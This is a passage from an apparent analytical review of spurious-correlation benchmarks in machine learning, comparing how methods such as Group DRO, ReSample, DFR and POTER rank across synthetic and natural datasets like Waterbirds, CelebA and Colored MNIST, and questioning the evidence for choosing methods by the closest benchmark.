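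To test a benchmark, they calculate its Pearson correlation with each of the others and plot these correlations against the difference in K. They then fit a straight line, and the steepness of its downward slope is the benchmark's score. A score of 0.41 means the fitted correlation falls by 0.41 for each additional unit of difference in K.

| Benchmark | Origin of the correlation | Convergent validity |
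|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Synthetic | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | Synthetic | 0.41 |
| CelebA | Natural | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | Natural | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | Natural | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST | Synthetic | 0.24 |
| MetaShift | Borderline | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | Natural | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | Synthetic | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI | Natural | −0.04 |

Benchmarks with synthetic correlations and benchmarks with naturally occurring ones both appear near the top and the bottom. This suggests that a correlation's origin does not determine whether a benchmark's results are informative, but the measure has several weaknesses.

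Each line is fitted to about ten points at most. Citybirds is a near-copy of Waterbirds with the same K, so each has at least one very similar benchmark at a difference of zero, which probably makes both of their lines steeper. CivilComments and MultiNLI are the only text benchmarks, and a line needs at least two points, so their scores have to use differences in K between text and image benchmarks, even though K isn't comparable between the two.

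There is also some circularity, because K measures how much reweighting the groups improves a network's performance on the worst group, and many of the ranked methods reweight or resample groups. These methods will therefore tend to rank similarly relative to ERM on two benchmarks with similar K, even if the benchmarks have little else in common.

K doesn't explain the pattern of agreement between the three main benchmarks in the 2023 results. CivilComments (K = 1.00) is closer in K to Waterbirds (1.32) than to CelebA (2.39), yet it agrees more with CelebA than with Waterbirds. This is only a weak objection, because comparing K across networks is problematic and single methods influence the correlations.

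### Choosing a method by the closest benchmark

To choose a method for a new dataset, Bell and colleagues recommend calculating the dataset's K, finding the valid benchmark with the closest K, and using the method that did best on that benchmark. They tested this on seven benchmarks and Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from different parts of the world, treating each in turn as the new dataset.

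They compared their rule with two simpler ones. One averages worst-group accuracy over all the benchmarks and always selects Group DRO. The other averages it over only the valid benchmarks and always selects ReSample.

| New dataset | Group DRO | ReSample | Closest benchmark and its best method | Score of that method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.22 | 85.37 | CheXpert: CBLoss | **87.41** |
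| CheXpert | 71.82 | **74.21** | Citybirds: ReWeight | 73.95 |
| Citybirds | **89.46** | 88.16 | Waterbirds: LISA | 88.52 |
| Colored MNIST | 70.83 | 70.99 | Waterbirds: LISA | **71.09** |
| MetaShift | 75.90 | **80.00** | Colored MNIST: LISA | 72.31 |
| NICO++ | 33.33 | **35.56** | MetaShift: ReSample | **35.56** |
| Waterbirds | 84.79 | 85.57 | Citybirds: ReWeight | **86.68** |
| Dollar Street | 58.65 | 58.81 | NICO++: Focal | **59.25** |
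| Average | 71.50 | 72.33 | | 71.85 |

Bell and colleagues report that using the closest benchmark to select a method gave the best result on five of the eight datasets. One of these was a tie on NICO++, where another rule also selected ReSample, which leaves four outright wins. If the three rules were equally good and the winner on each dataset were random, this rule would have about a one in four chance of winning on at least four datasets.

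The margins are also small. The worst test group in CelebA has 180 images, so one more correct answer in one of the three runs adds 0.19 points to the average, which is the rule's entire lead on CelebA. The rule leads by 0.10 points on Colored MNIST and 0.44 on Dollar Street. Its lead is larger only on Waterbirds, at 1.11 points, where the closest benchmark is Citybirds, a near-copy of Waterbirds.

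By contrast, the rule lost 7.7 points when it failed on MetaShift. MetaShift has a K of 0.18, far from the 0.80 of Colored MNIST, the closest valid benchmark. This one loss makes the rule's average lower than that of always using ReSample. A developer with a dataset unlike any of the benchmarks would be better off with a method that does reasonably well everywhere. Bell and colleagues name CRT, ReWeight, ReSample and Group DRO as methods with high and fairly stable scores.

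The experiment hardly tests whether results carry over from synthetic to natural correlations, because it mostly used the synthetic benchmarks (Waterbirds, Citybirds and Colored MNIST) to choose methods for one another. The only clear case of using a synthetic benchmark to choose a method for a natural one is Citybirds and CheXpert, where the result is encouraging. The rule chose ReWeight, which came within 0.3 points of ReSample and beat Group DRO by 2.1 points on CheXpert.

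### Result tables from 2025 and 2026

Papers that introduce new methods provide further comparisons. Researchers proposing a method choose which older ones to include, usually strong or well-known ones, and have an interest in their own coming first. The tables in these papers are therefore better for checking whether the earlier pattern recurs than for measuring agreement precisely.

Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, introduce a method called POTER. It weights training examples by how closely their features match those of a reference set, in which examples that break the correlation get most of the weight. The paper compares 12 methods, 11 of which have scores on all four main benchmarks. These scores give the following Spearman correlations:

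| Pair | Origin | All 11 methods | Without ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST and Waterbirds | Both synthetic | 0.24 | −0.02 |
| Colored MNIST and CelebA | Synthetic and natural | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Colored MNIST and CivilComments | Synthetic and natural | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Waterbirds and CelebA | Synthetic and natural | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Waterbirds and CivilComments | Synthetic and natural | 0.24 | 0.04 |
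| CelebA and CivilComments | Both natural | 0.59 | 0.47 |

Over all 11 methods, rankings correlate more strongly between the two natural datasets than between synthetic and natural datasets, where the average correlation is 0.45. But the highest correlation is between Colored MNIST, the most artificial of the four datasets, and CelebA. The correlation between the two synthetic datasets, Colored MNIST and Waterbirds, is among the lowest in the table, though it should be high if origin largely determined how methods rank.

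DFR, AFR and LEIA account for much of this disagreement. Like DFR, AFR retrains only the last layer, but it gives extra weight to high-loss examples. LEIA uses low-rank adaptation, which makes a small, restricted change to a trained model. All three score above 90% on Waterbirds but no more than 60% on Colored MNIST, where seven of the other eight methods score between 67% and 74%. A developer who used only one of these synthetic benchmarks would therefore judge the three methods strong or weak depending on which one they chose.

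Every correlation falls when ERM is excluded. ERM ranks last on three of the four benchmarks and second from last on CivilComments, but this agreement is not very informative because everyone expects the other methods to beat ERM.

Waterbirds may agree poorly with the other benchmarks partly because it can no longer separate the best methods. The top six in this comparison score between 90.2% and 90.9%, a range smaller than the standard error of a single score, which is about 1.2 points. Jo and colleagues also report two scores for AFR on Waterbirds, 90.4% in the main comparison and 88.3% in the label-noise experiment with no noise added. The lower score would move AFR from fourth place to eighth.

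The methods in this table also differ in how they use group labels. Group DRO, LISA, DFR and PDE (which starts with a small part of the training data and gradually adds more) use them in training. The others, apart from ERM, use them only in validation. As in the 2023 results, some of the agreement could therefore reflect these differences in label use.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, compare seven methods, including their own, SCER, which penalizes a network for encoding differences between domains in its features. The table below gives each method's worst-group accuracy. Their version of Colored MNIST has a correlation of 80%.

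| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Colored MNIST | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 | 62.6 | 30.9 | 82.6 |
| Group DRO | 78.6 | 89.0 | 73.1 | 85.6 |
| LISA | 88.7 | 86.3 | 73.2 | 84.1 |
| ReSample | 77.7 | 87.4 | 72.2 | 85.6 |
| PDE | 90.3 | 91.0 | 72.9 | 78.1 |
| ElRep | 88.8 | 91.4 | 46.5 | 72.1 |
| SCER | 91.2 | 91.4 | 73.6 | 86.7 |

Here the Spearman correlation between Waterbirds and CelebA is 0.83, far higher than in the other results. But CelebA's correlation with Colored MNIST is only 0.31, compared with 0.70 in Jo and colleagues' results. Waterbirds and CelebA have almost no correlation with MetaShift (0.03 and 0.00).

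The source of the scores could explain much of this. Park and colleagues took the Waterbirds and CelebA scores of PDE and ElRep from earlier papers, including the one that introduced PDE, and ran both methods themselves on Colored MNIST and MetaShift. ElRep, which penalizes large values in a network's final features, ties for first on CelebA, where its score was copied, but comes last on MetaShift and second from last on Colored MNIST. The method may suit some datasets better than others. Those who introduce a method may also tune it more carefully than those who later use it as a baseline.

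Several of the remaining scores come from Yang and colleagues, so this table is not independent evidence. The choice of source alone can change a method's rank. Group DRO scores 78.6% on Waterbirds here, fifth of seven, but 90.6% in Jo and colleagues' comparison, third of 11. That 12-point gap is larger than most of the differences between methods in these tables.

The differences between methods were larger in an experiment by Jo and colleagues, who compared four methods after randomly flipping a share of the training labels in Waterbirds and CelebA. One of the methods, KNN-RAD, uses similar examples to correct labels before it retrains the last layer.

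| Method | Waterbirds, no added noise | CelebA, no added noise | Waterbirds, 30% flipped | CelebA, 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POTER | 90.9 | 90.4 | 85.3 | 78.2 |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0 | 83.9 | 68.9 | 70.2 |
| AFR | 88.3 | 80.9 | 52.9 | 58.8 |
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 89.3 | 52.2 | 54.8 |

Without added noise, three of the four methods score within half a point of each other on Waterbirds, and the two benchmarks rank the four differently. With 20% or 30% of labels flipped, the two rankings match. Four methods can be ranked in 24 ways, so a match at one noise level could happen by chance about 4% of the time. The test also favours methods designed for wrong labels, including the paper's own. Still, a synthetic and a natural benchmark can agree on the ranking when something, such as label noise, affects the methods very differently, even if they disagree about methods with nearly tied scores.
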